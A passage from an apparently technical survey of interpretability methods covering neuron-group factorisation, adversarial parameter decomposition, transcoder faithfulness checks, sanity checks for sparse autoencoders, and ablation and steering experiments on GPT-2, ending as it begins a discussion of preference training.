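Over 75% of the groups scored above zero in most of the layers tested. In Llama, the average ranged from 2.99 in the first layer to 0.48 in the last. If the logarithm is natural, these correspond to ratios of about 20 and 1.6. The groups generally matched or beat the public SAEs, and they beat the small SAEs. The small SAEs were a weak baseline, because SAEs normally train on many millions of tokens and the researchers found them unstable on so little text. The public SAEs' descriptions came from Neuronpedia, while the groups' descriptions came from a different process, which could explain some of the difference between their scores.

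A second test used steering, which means amplifying a feature while the model writes. The researchers prompted the model with "I think that" and tried each feature at seven strengths and with both signs. A language model gave the text separate scores from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and for fluency. The researchers combined the two scores with the harmonic mean and kept each feature's best result.

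They also included a supervised baseline, difference-in-means, which takes the difference between the average vector for 72 sentences about a concept and the average vector for 72 neutral sentences. The neuron groups beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means, although SNMF uses no labelled examples. The scores were modest in absolute terms. On a scale that goes up to 2, the average combined score with 100 groups in Llama was 0.10 in the first layer, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in the last layer.

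Allowing more neurons per group by keeping 10% of the weights instead of 1% lowered the steering score in layer 23 from 0.45 to 0.34. The paper calls 1% the best setting on both tests, but on the sentence test 10% scored slightly higher in four of six layers.

Neither test measures how much of the layer's output 100 groups can reproduce. A set of groups could pass both tests and still leave out most of what the layer does. A factorisation fitted to 200 sentences about 20 concepts has probably missed nearly everything the layer does on other text. The researchers have not yet tried more than 500 groups.

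### Neurons shared between related groups

Because the groups consist of actual neurons, we can check which neurons appear in the groups for several related concepts. Shafran and colleagues found groups for each day of the week and separated the neurons common to all seven days from those that belong to only one. They then gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that", amplified each set of neurons, and measured how the scores for the names of the seven days changed.

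| Neurons amplified | Change for its own day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared by all seven | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day | |

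The shared neurons promote days in general, and the others select one day mostly by suppressing the rest. The Tuesday neurons rely almost entirely on suppression.

The researchers looked for the same pattern more widely by factoring the groups into fewer, broader ones. In the time-related text, the Saturday and Sunday groups merged into "weekend". For 93 broad groups in Llama, they compared the 50 tokens that each broad group promoted most with the top ten tokens of each narrower group inside it. On average, the broad group's list contained 46% of the narrower groups' top tokens, compared with 5% for unrelated groups. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%.

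These results suggest an explanation for feature splitting in SAEs besides the sparsity objective. Some of the specific features may correspond to real combinations of neurons. "Tuesday" and "day of the week" would then both be correct descriptions at different levels of detail.

### Splitting the weights into pieces the model can do without

Unlike SNMF, whose results depend on the text it factors, SVD uses only the weight matrix. Parameter decomposition also splits the weights, but chooses the pieces by their effect on the model's predictions. The approach began with attribution-based parameter decomposition, which wrote a network's parameters as a sum of vectors, chosen so that only a few are needed for each input. Stochastic parameter decomposition reduced the computation required by using small pieces of single matrices and testing them by removing pieces at random, but researchers applied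 both methods mainly to toy models.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small language model with a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W=\sum_c u_c w_c^\top+\Delta$$

Each piece $u_c w_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix, like a term in an SVD. It multiplies $u_c$ by the dot product of $w_c$ with the matrix's input. Unlike singular directions, the directions of the pieces don't have to be perpendicular, and a matrix can have more pieces than dimensions. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the pieces leave out, so the pieces and $\Delta$ always add up exactly to the original matrix.

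In an MLP layer, a piece of the output matrix turns a pattern of neuron activations into a fixed output vector, much like a group in SNMF. A piece of the input matrix takes one direction of the residual stream and raises or lowers the inputs of many neurons. The model's nonlinearity stays between the two.

To decide which pieces the model needs on a given token, VPD trains a second network that takes in the model's hidden activations and gives each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. An importance of 1 means that the piece must stay. An importance of 0 means that we should be able to remove it, wholly or partly, without changing the model's predictions. VPD checks this by multiplying each piece by

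$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1$$

A piece with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can have any strength $r_c$ from 0 to 1. The remainder $\Delta$ always has importance 0.

### The five losses

Training adjusts the pieces and the importance network together to minimise a weighted sum of five losses, two of which test the removals. The **stochastic reconstruction loss** draws every $r_c$ at random and measures the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the model with the weakened pieces. Each training step does this for a random selection of the weight matrices, so training covers removals in one matrix as well as in many.

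Random removals rarely include the worst case. The **adversarial reconstruction loss** therefore uses the same KL divergence but chooses the $r_c$ by gradient ascent to maximize it. Restarting this search at every training step would take a lot of compute, so the method stores the current values of $r_c$ and improves them a little each time. In a control run without this loss, some combinations of removals made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

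A decomposition could satisfy both tests by calling every piece important. The **importance minimality loss** prevents this by penalising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,c}g_{t,c}^{\,p}$$

where $t$ runs over the $N$ tokens in a batch. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At 2 the loss is easier to minimise, and at 0.4 it is closer to a count of the important pieces. The weight on this loss needs careful tuning, because too much leads to poor predictions and too little leaves too many pieces active.

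A low count isn't enough, because one piece can combine two unrelated mechanisms. If the mechanisms have different input directions but the same output vector, their sum $u(w_A+w_B)^\top$ still has rank one. The **frequency minimality loss** penalises pieces that are important often:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,c}g_{t,c}^{\,p}\,\log_2\Big(1+\sum_{t'}g_{t',c}^{\,p}\Big)$$

Suppose a combined piece has importance 1 on eight tokens in a batch, and splitting it would give two pieces with importance 1 on four tokens each. The importance loss is the same either way, since the importances add up to 8 in both cases. The frequency loss is $8\log_2 9$, or about 25.4, for the combined piece and $2\times4\log_2 5$, or about 18.6, for the two separate pieces, which pushes training toward the split. The researchers added the frequency loss after seeing pieces with two roles, one for positive and one for negative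 activations.

Finally, a **penalty on the remainder** keeps the squared entries of $\Delta$ small. The remainder can have a high rank and might otherwise contain computations that none of the pieces describe.

### Why any combination must be removable

VPD has to treat two pieces as important even if their effects cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a token's score and another subtracts 3. Removing either one alone would change the score, but removing both would not. Both would therefore count as unimportant under a simpler test that removes all the unimportant pieces at once and checks that the predictions stay the same.

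The simpler test also allows decompositions unrelated to the model. For each text in the training data, we could invent a separate set of weights that gives the right predictions on that text, and label it important only for that text. Removing everything else would leave the predictions on each text intact, but the decomposition would just be a lookup table.

The stricter test also discourages feature splitting. Suppose the model adds 1 to a score in ten contexts, and a decomposition uses a separate piece for each context, although any of the pieces would add 1 in all ten. With only the right piece switched on, the result is correct. If the other nine have random strengths averaging one half, the result is about 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the reconstruction fails. Transcoders are not tested this way, because their inactive features are always exactly zero.

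There is also a practical benefit. If one set of pieces explains the model's behaviour on one text and a second set explains it on another, the two sets together should explain its behaviour on both. We need this property to build a general account of the model from explanations of single examples.

However, the requirement is too strict if taken literally. If 100 unused pieces each add or subtract 0.1 at random, their sum is usually no larger than about 1, which the model can tolerate. A search that removes all the negative ones leaves a sum of around 5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count these pieces as important, so in their evaluation they make the search use the same removals for every text in a batch. It then has to find a weakness that affects many texts, because a selection tuned to the noise in one text won't work on the others.

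### What VPD found in a small language model

The researchers trained a model with 67 million parameters, a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and four layers of 3,072 neurons each. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, including 3,584 for the output matrix of each MLP layer. Only 9,972 pieces ended up with an average importance above one in a million. On a typical token, about 205 pieces across the attention and MLP layers had an importance above zero.

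The next table gives the model's loss on held-out text when the remainder is left out. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
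| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The loss of 2.72 shows only that the remainder is small. The loss of 2.94 with only the important pieces is a better test of the pieces. That increase of 0.23 brings the loss back to its level after 12% of the model's training. Keeping the supposedly unimportant pieces at random strength also gives a lower loss than removing them, so together they must still contribute something useful.

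The adversarial results are weaker. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a KL divergence of only about 8, so removing some combinations of "unimportant" pieces makes the predictions much worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that some failures are acceptable if nobody is likely to try those combinations in practice, but they don't know how much robustness is enough, and they expect that better training could achieve more.

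### Comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with transcoders, the researchers replaced all four MLP layers of the same model at once. They tested per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, both trained in the standard way to reproduce each layer's output. VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active components, whether the researchers counted components per matrix or per MLP layer. The result also held for the same number of active parameters.

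But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, which is closer to what the comparison measures. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD no longer had a consistent advantage. The results depended on whether each replacement received the original model's activations or activations that included the errors of earlier replacements. The table shows the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and for VPD.

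| Replacement | Original inputs | Inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for but failed badly under the others, which suggests that they had learned to compensate for particular errors as well as copy the layers. VPD's performance varied much less across conditions, perhaps because its training includes many kinds of partial removal. Transcoders trained on one layer at a time fell in between, raising the loss by only 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced a single layer but by 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four.

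VPD's pieces scored about as well on an interpretability test as the features of transcoders with standard training, and better than those of transcoders trained on the final predictions. In the test, a language model saw several texts on which a component was active and one on which it wasn't, and had to pick the odd one out, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. VPD's scores depend on ignoring importances below 0.1, which improves them greatly and raises the model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. Many of the pieces the researchers describe come from attention matrices. One is active on "and", "or", "but" and "&", while another was automatically labeled as having no clear pattern.

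VPD showed much less feature splitting than transcoders. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces available, the number of live pieces stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, under a slightly stricter definition of "alive". The number of live transcoder features grew roughly in line with the number available. The researchers also compared a transcoder with 4,000 features to one with 32,000, and found that 57.0% of the features in the smaller one resembled several features in the larger one. When they compared a small VPD decomposition with a large one, the figure was only 2.7%.

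The 2.7% figure is weaker evidence against splitting than the steady number of live pieces, because VPD's pieces often have no close match in another run. When the researchers trained VPD again from different random starting values, the average similarity between a piece and its closest counterpart was 0.48 for output vectors and 0.28 for whole pieces, compared with 0.81 for the output vectors of standard per-layer transcoders. The low similarity also raises doubt about whether VPD has found the model's mechanisms or just one of many sets of pieces that would work equally well. The researchers consider the second possibility quite plausible and think it may apply to other methods too.

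### Cost and unexplained steps

VPD takes a lot of compute for the size of the model. Judging by its dimensions, the importance network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyses. Training VPD used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model and 26 times the number used to train the transcoders. The importance network also takes the whole text as input, including later tokens, so its estimate of whether a piece matters on a given token can depend on information that the model doesn't have at that point.

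Bushnaq and colleagues made one direct edit to the weights. They changed the output vector of a single piece, which altered how the model predicts emoticons. Such an edit is harder with a transcoder feature, which has no exact counterpart in the model's weights.

Even a good label for every piece would not explain the nonlinearity, because pieces of the input matrix interact inside the neurons. If one piece adds 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another subtracts 3, the neuron is inactive, and removing the second piece would activate it. To explain the layer, we would need to know which pieces interact in this way and on what text. The researchers' early measurements suggest that these interactions are simpler than they could have been, but their explanations of the model's behaviour do not yet include them.

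## Checking that a replacement computes the way the layer does

A transcoder can closely match a layer's output and have features that are easy to describe, but still use different steps from the layer. Similarly, two programs can sort every list correctly, one by swapping neighbouring items and the other by merging shorter lists, and nobody could tell from the sorted lists which program produced them. A replacement is mechanistically faithful if it computes its output by the same steps as the original.

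Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that differences in computation became a more serious problem with the move from SAEs to transcoders. If an SAE's features are readable and rebuild a vector accurately, they are a fair account of what the vector contains. A transcoder computes the layer's output itself, and we then treat its computation as an explanation of the layer's. If the transcoder and the layer compute the output differently, they may agree on ordinary text but disagree on inputs unlike the training data, so the explanation could fail without warning.

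Olah found that a transcoder for a single layer can compute differently from that layer, even though it has only one nonlinear step in which to reproduce the layer's real output. Having only one step does limit how much the two computations can differ, just as two sorting programs that had to hold the same list in memory after every step would probably be the same program.

### A transcoder that memorises one input

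Olah's example is a layer that returns the absolute value of each input coordinate, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i=|x_i|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the ordinary training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds almost exactly the original neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs the same point, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$. The layer has no special mechanism for $p$ and processes it with three separate neurons, but the transcoder developed what Olah calls a datapoint feature, which adds

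$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

to the output. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$. On the repeated point, $p\cdot x=3$, so the activation is 1 and the output is $p$, which is correct. One feature now does the work of three. The transcoder's ordinary features for those three coordinates also rotated so that they stay inactive on $p$.

We can see that the mechanism is wrong by lowering the first coordinate from 1 to 0.5. The original layer returns (0.5, 1, 1) for the first three coordinates. If the datapoint feature is still the only active one, its activation falls to 0.5 and the transcoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

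Datapoint features need both a repeated input and a sparsity penalty, and Olah found that the product of the two determines whether they form. Real training text has plenty of repeated passages, such as software licences. A language model may well memorise some of these itself, in which case a datapoint feature would be faithful. We can't tell from the feature alone whether the model memorised the passage.

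### Matching the Jacobian

The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the change in each output coordinate for a small change in each input coordinate. At $p$, the Jacobians for the first three coordinates are

$$J_{\text{layer}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two networks have the same output at $p$, but in the transcoder every output depends on all three inputs. Olah therefore adds the squared difference between the Jacobians, $\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2$, to the training loss. In this example the added term is 6, with each wrong entry contributing 1.

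The Jacobian of a ReLU layer is the sum of each active neuron's output vector times its input direction. Reordering the neurons or rescaling one of them doesn't change this sum, so it captures what the weights do on a given input without depending on those arbitrary choices.

For a residual stream of 4,000 dimensions, the matrix has 16 million entries per token, which makes the full comparison very expensive. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector $v$ and compares the results:

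$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v-J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\rVert^2$$

If the entries of $v$ are 1 or −1 at random, the squared difference in our example is 12 when all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is 6, as before.

Adding this penalty removed the datapoint feature, although the ordinary features for the three coordinates remained slightly rotated. A transcoder could also learn to satisfy the penalty without fixing its mechanism. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias can have an activation of only 0.001 and still respond steeply to small changes in the input. Such a feature would correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to the output or to a penalty on the sum of activations. Olah found that the tanh penalty helps significantly because it is closer to counting active features. He also suggests penalising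 each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

If the original layer uses superposition, matching its Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. Suppose a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other features. When the feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones for the other things those neurons represent. A transcoder that matched all ten singular values would be copying side effects of how the layer stores its features. Nobody knows how much of the mismatch in a real model is harmless in this way, and Olah presents the proposal as preliminary.

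Some differences between a transcoder and its layer make an explanation longer without making it wrong. Olah treats this as a separate problem of simplicity. His example is a continuous structure that many separate features approximate accurately. It can be hard to tell whether an explanation is wrong or only longer. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report in a 2025 review that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, and the features for single addition facts described earlier may be a case of this. If the model places numbers on a helix and adds them with trigonometric operations, as other work suggests, those features give the right sums by a different algorithm from the model's.

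### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders have more room to diverge, because one feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers. The toy example mentioned earlier is a two-layer model that researchers built by hand to compute

$$(a\ \mathrm{XOR}\ b)\ \mathrm{AND}\ (c\ \mathrm{XOR}\ d)$$

Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

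$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, $i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is active only if both XORs are true.

| $a, b, c, d$ | $e, f, g, h$ | Sum | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. When each layer had its own transcoder, the second layer's transcoder took its input from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly using eight live features, all in the first layer. Four of these each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true and wrote the final answer directly. The other four detected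 that one of the XORs was false.

For example, the feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is active only on the combination in the first row of the table. It can add 1 to $e$ and $g$ in the first layer and 1 to $i$ in the second. Someone who traced this circuit would conclude that $i$ is computed directly from the inputs. But in the real model, $i$ depends on the intermediate results, and removing the second layer's neuron removes the answer.

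The usual measures of an attribution graph would not reveal the problem. The reconstruction is perfect, so no influence passes through error nodes, and the replacement and completeness scores would both be 1 even though the circuit skips a step.

These scores can also disagree with other measures of quality. When Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders to match the model's predictions, KL divergence improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a JumpReLU transcoder for Qwen3-8B had a worse FVU than a TopK one (32.2% against 27.6%) but a slightly better replacement score, probably because it had more active features.

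### Why sparsity favours the shortcut

A transcoder that copied the toy model neuron by neuron would have three active features on the first row of the table, for $e$, $g$ and $i$, while the shortcut needs only one. The general reason is that once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little penalty. A TopK transcoder counts only active features, so further output vectors aren't penalized at all.

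The standard JumpReLU penalty does apply to them, but it is smaller than it would be for separate features, because it uses the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined together. A feature with output vectors of length 1 in nine layers has a joint length of $\sqrt9=3$, while nine features that each write a vector of length 1 to a single layer have lengths that add up to 9. The tanh in the penalty reduces the penalty on the long vector further.

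The same property lets a cross-layer transcoder merge a chain of repeated features, which is its main attraction. But a feature that persists through ten layers and a shortcut that bypasses nine of them can look identical in the transcoder's weights.

### Evidence from language models

If the explanation is right, cross-layer transcoders should rely too much on early layers. In GPT-2 small, the researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on 100 million tokens with otherwise matching settings. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer one had similar numbers in every layer.

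They also traced dozens of prompts through Gemma 2 2B. With per-layer transcoders, all depths contributed fairly evenly to the answer. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers. The two sets of transcoders came from different groups, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gap. We would also expect some shift towards early layers from a faithful cross-layer transcoder, because it represents a persistent feature once, at the layer where the feature starts.

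Results on Qwen3-8B agree only in part, and they show that active features need not be extremely concentrated in the first layer. Zhuo and colleagues gave a cross-layer transcoder 360 active features per token and let training divide them among the 36 layers. The third layer received 13.8 on average, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, which fits the idea that early features are easy to reuse. But the number peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, among the middle layers that are hardest to reconstruct, and fell to 0.9 in the last layer.

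The most detailed comparison uses the MIT software licence, where Gemma 2 2B has to continue "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer transcoders showed two groups of features working together, one promoting forms of "sell" and one promoting present-tense verbs. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 other prompts containing lists of such verbs and on none of 20 controls. Reversing the verb features moderately changed the answer to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features. Its graph connected the answer mainly to features for individual tokens in the first two layers, as if the model had memorised the text.

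The two graphs lead to different predictions about new text, because general grammar would carry over to an unfamiliar licence but a memorised sequence would not. The experiments on the verb features favour the per-layer account. However, nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers accept that the intermediate step might be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders. All their evidence from language models is similarly indirect.

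### Does the difference matter?

One reader of the work asked for inputs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. We can do this for a lookup table made of features like the one above. With $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the original model has $e=2$ and therefore $i=1$. The lookup feature gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(2+1+1-1-3)=0$, and so do the corresponding features for the other three combinations. (The trained transcoder has different weights and might behave differently.)

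The researchers welcomed the suggestion but did not want to define faithfulness by such tests. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools, and an explanation of one would be wrong about the other. The reader replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. That standard seems reasonable for predicting behaviour, but it is too weak for checking whether a model did the intermediate calculations it describes, because a lookup table might give all the same answers.

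Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute the toy function, so a one-layer account might be acceptable. The reader also suggested that the transcoder might have missed a feature in the licence example. The researchers replied that the original model uses two steps even though one layer would be enough, and that they expect sparsity to encourage transcoders to miss middle-layer features. One example is not enough to show that this error is systematic, and the researchers said they were working on more cases.

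Their preferred remedy was to penalize each layer's output vector separately, which removes the reduction in penalty from combining them. A reader who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers. This is an informal report, but it suggests that the reduction is not the main cause. Limiting each feature to the next few layers would prevent long jumps more directly, although a feature could still skip steps within its range.

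### Random models and damaged dictionaries

The shortcut features in the toy model are easy to describe, so interpretability scores would not have exposed them. These scores can be high even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the SAE features scored about as well on the fuzzing test for the random copies as for the trained models. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

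A random network still gives each token the same starting vector every time, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, and the scores fell to near chance.

Heap and colleagues could separate trained from random models by measuring how many different tokens activate a feature. If $q_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation on its top passages, the entropy is

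$$H=-\sum_t q_t\log_2 q_t$$

A feature's token entropy is 0 if it responds to one token and 3 if it responds equally to eight. Average entropy rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in random models. High entropy alone does not indicate quality, because the control also had high entropy. Only the trained models had features that responded to many tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

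The researchers claim only that average scores fail to show anything extra SAEs may find in trained models. They studied the residual stream rather than MLP outputs, so the size of the effect may differ for transcoders.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the parts are right either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

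One study compared normal SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with versions in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal SAEs, and 0.73 for editing facts in the model, against 0.72. However, these baselines may have learned a good deal. One of them only required each output vector to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point. Such a vector can also have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random vectors in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

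Chanin took a public SAE for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and either shuffled its output vectors, so that each feature added the wrong vector to the output, or replaced its weights with random ones while keeping L0 the same. Chanin did not retrain anything afterward. The table gives the scores on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original | Shuffled outputs | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying text from a few features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
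| The same, with a larger set of tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Damaging one classifier but not related ones | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Removing a misleading cue from a classifier | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Changing one fact about an entity but not others | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the output vectors did not change the first three benchmark scores, because those benchmarks use only the activations. An SAE whose features all write the wrong vectors can therefore score perfectly on them. All six scores fell with random weights, but without measuring that random baseline, someone could mistake 0.744 for the score of a weak but meaningful SAE.

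The damage changed scores on the two classifier-editing benchmarks, but these benchmarks have other faults. The original's score of 0.046 varied by 0.029 between runs, so it may not reliably beat the damaged versions. At some settings, SAEs scored lower on both benchmarks the longer they trained. On artificial data, a perfect set of features scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on the test with the misleading cue. The fact-editing benchmark looks best here, but it needs a real language model, so Chanin could not check it against known features.

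### Checks, from the cheapest to the most demanding

1. **Shuffle the output vectors and recompute every score.** If a score does not change, it cannot support any claim about what the features do to the output.
2. **Repeat the analysis on a model with random weights.** A clear gap rules out the possibility that the scores reflect only the text and the architecture.
3. **Measure the error on text unlike the training data, layer by layer.** This can rule out a replacement that works only on familiar inputs, but not one that reaches the same outputs by other steps.
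4. **Compare the Jacobians.** A close match on varied inputs makes datapoint features and other false dependencies unlikely. For a cross-layer transcoder, the comparison should cover each layer's response to its own input. In the XOR example, raising $e$ between the layers raises $i$ in the original model and does nothing in the transcoder.
5. **Compare cross-layer with per-layer transcoders on the same prompts.** If a layer has active neurons but almost no features, or the two graphs tell different stories, the cross-layer version may have skipped a step. Agreement makes this less likely, but both could share an error.
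6. **Break the connection between two layers in the original model.** Remove the earlier layer's contribution from the later layer's input while leaving it in the residual stream. If the behaviour survives, the later layer did not need that contribution as an intermediate step. If it fails, a one-step explanation is wrong.
7. **Remove combinations of the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant.** If the behaviour survives even an adversarial search for harmful combinations, like the one used in parameter decomposition, the explanation is unlikely to have left out a necessary mechanism.

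## Testing a component by changing it

A model's answer may not depend on a component, even if the component has a clear label and makes a large contribution. We can test for this dependence by changing the component's activation partway through a run, letting the later layers compute from the new value, and checking whether the answer changes. Ablation sets the activation to zero or to its average over a dataset, patching replaces it with its value on another prompt, and steering multiplies it by a chosen factor or holds it at a chosen value.

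These changes can give very different results. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 3 when it is singular. The lead of "are", meaning its score minus the score of "is", equals this activation minus a constant 4 that comes from the rest of the model.

| Change to the neuron | Activation, plural subject | Lead of "are" | Activation, singular subject | Lead of "are" |
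|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Set to zero | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Set to average | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Swapped between prompts | 3 | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| Doubled | 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

With the neuron at zero, the model prefers "is" after both subjects, so this test alone could suggest that the neuron promotes "are" regardless of the subject. Zeroing shows that the model needs the neuron's contribution, but the model may need only the constant part. Arora and colleagues found 12 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that were active in every dataset they tried and at many token positions. They excluded these by hand, because neurons that are always active seem to carry no information about a particular task.

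Setting the activation to its average keeps the constant part and removes the variation. The lead falls to zero on both prompts, so the lead depends on the variation. But this result also depends on the dataset used to compute the average. If every sentence in that dataset had a plural subject, the average would be 5, and the ablation would change nothing on plural prompts.

Swapping the neuron's activations between the two prompts reverses both answers. If the prompts differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, this is good evidence that the neuron carries that information. Doubling the activation shows only that the neuron can push the model towards "are", and the doubled value may never occur in ordinary text.

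### Steering GPT-2 away from toxic text

In their 2022 study of concepts in the vocabulary, Geva and colleagues used steering to make GPT-2 less toxic. They searched the neurons' token lists for coherent sets of positive words, such as "safe" and "thank", and picked ten neurons in under five minutes. They held these neurons at a relatively high activation of 3 while GPT-2 continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text. An automated service rated the continuations.

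The table compares this with three other methods. One uses ten neurons chosen by automated toxicity ratings of their top tokens. Self-debiasing suppresses words that become more likely when the prompt encourages toxicity, and the word filter bans a fixed list of words. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
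|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten neurons chosen by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten neurons chosen by automated ratings | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | not given |

The hand-picked neurons cut toxic continuations by 47% but also made the model worse at prediction. Holding the other ten neurons at the same activation cut toxic continuations by only 10%. The effect therefore depends on what the neurons promote, and disturbing ten arbitrary neurons would probably not have produced it.

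The experiment supports the token lists as descriptions of what the output vectors do, but it is not evidence that GPT-2 normally uses these neurons to avoid toxic text. Holding an activation at 3 bypasses the neuron's input direction, so the neuron contributes the same vector on every token. Adding that vector directly to the residual stream would give the same result. In the unmodified model, all ten neurons might be inactive on these prompts. To test normal use, we would need to find prompts on which the neurons are active and the model produces non-toxic text, then ablate the neurons there.

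### What preference training changes

The difference between what a neuron can do and what the model uses it for also matters when explaining the effects of training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They used 24,576 pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation.

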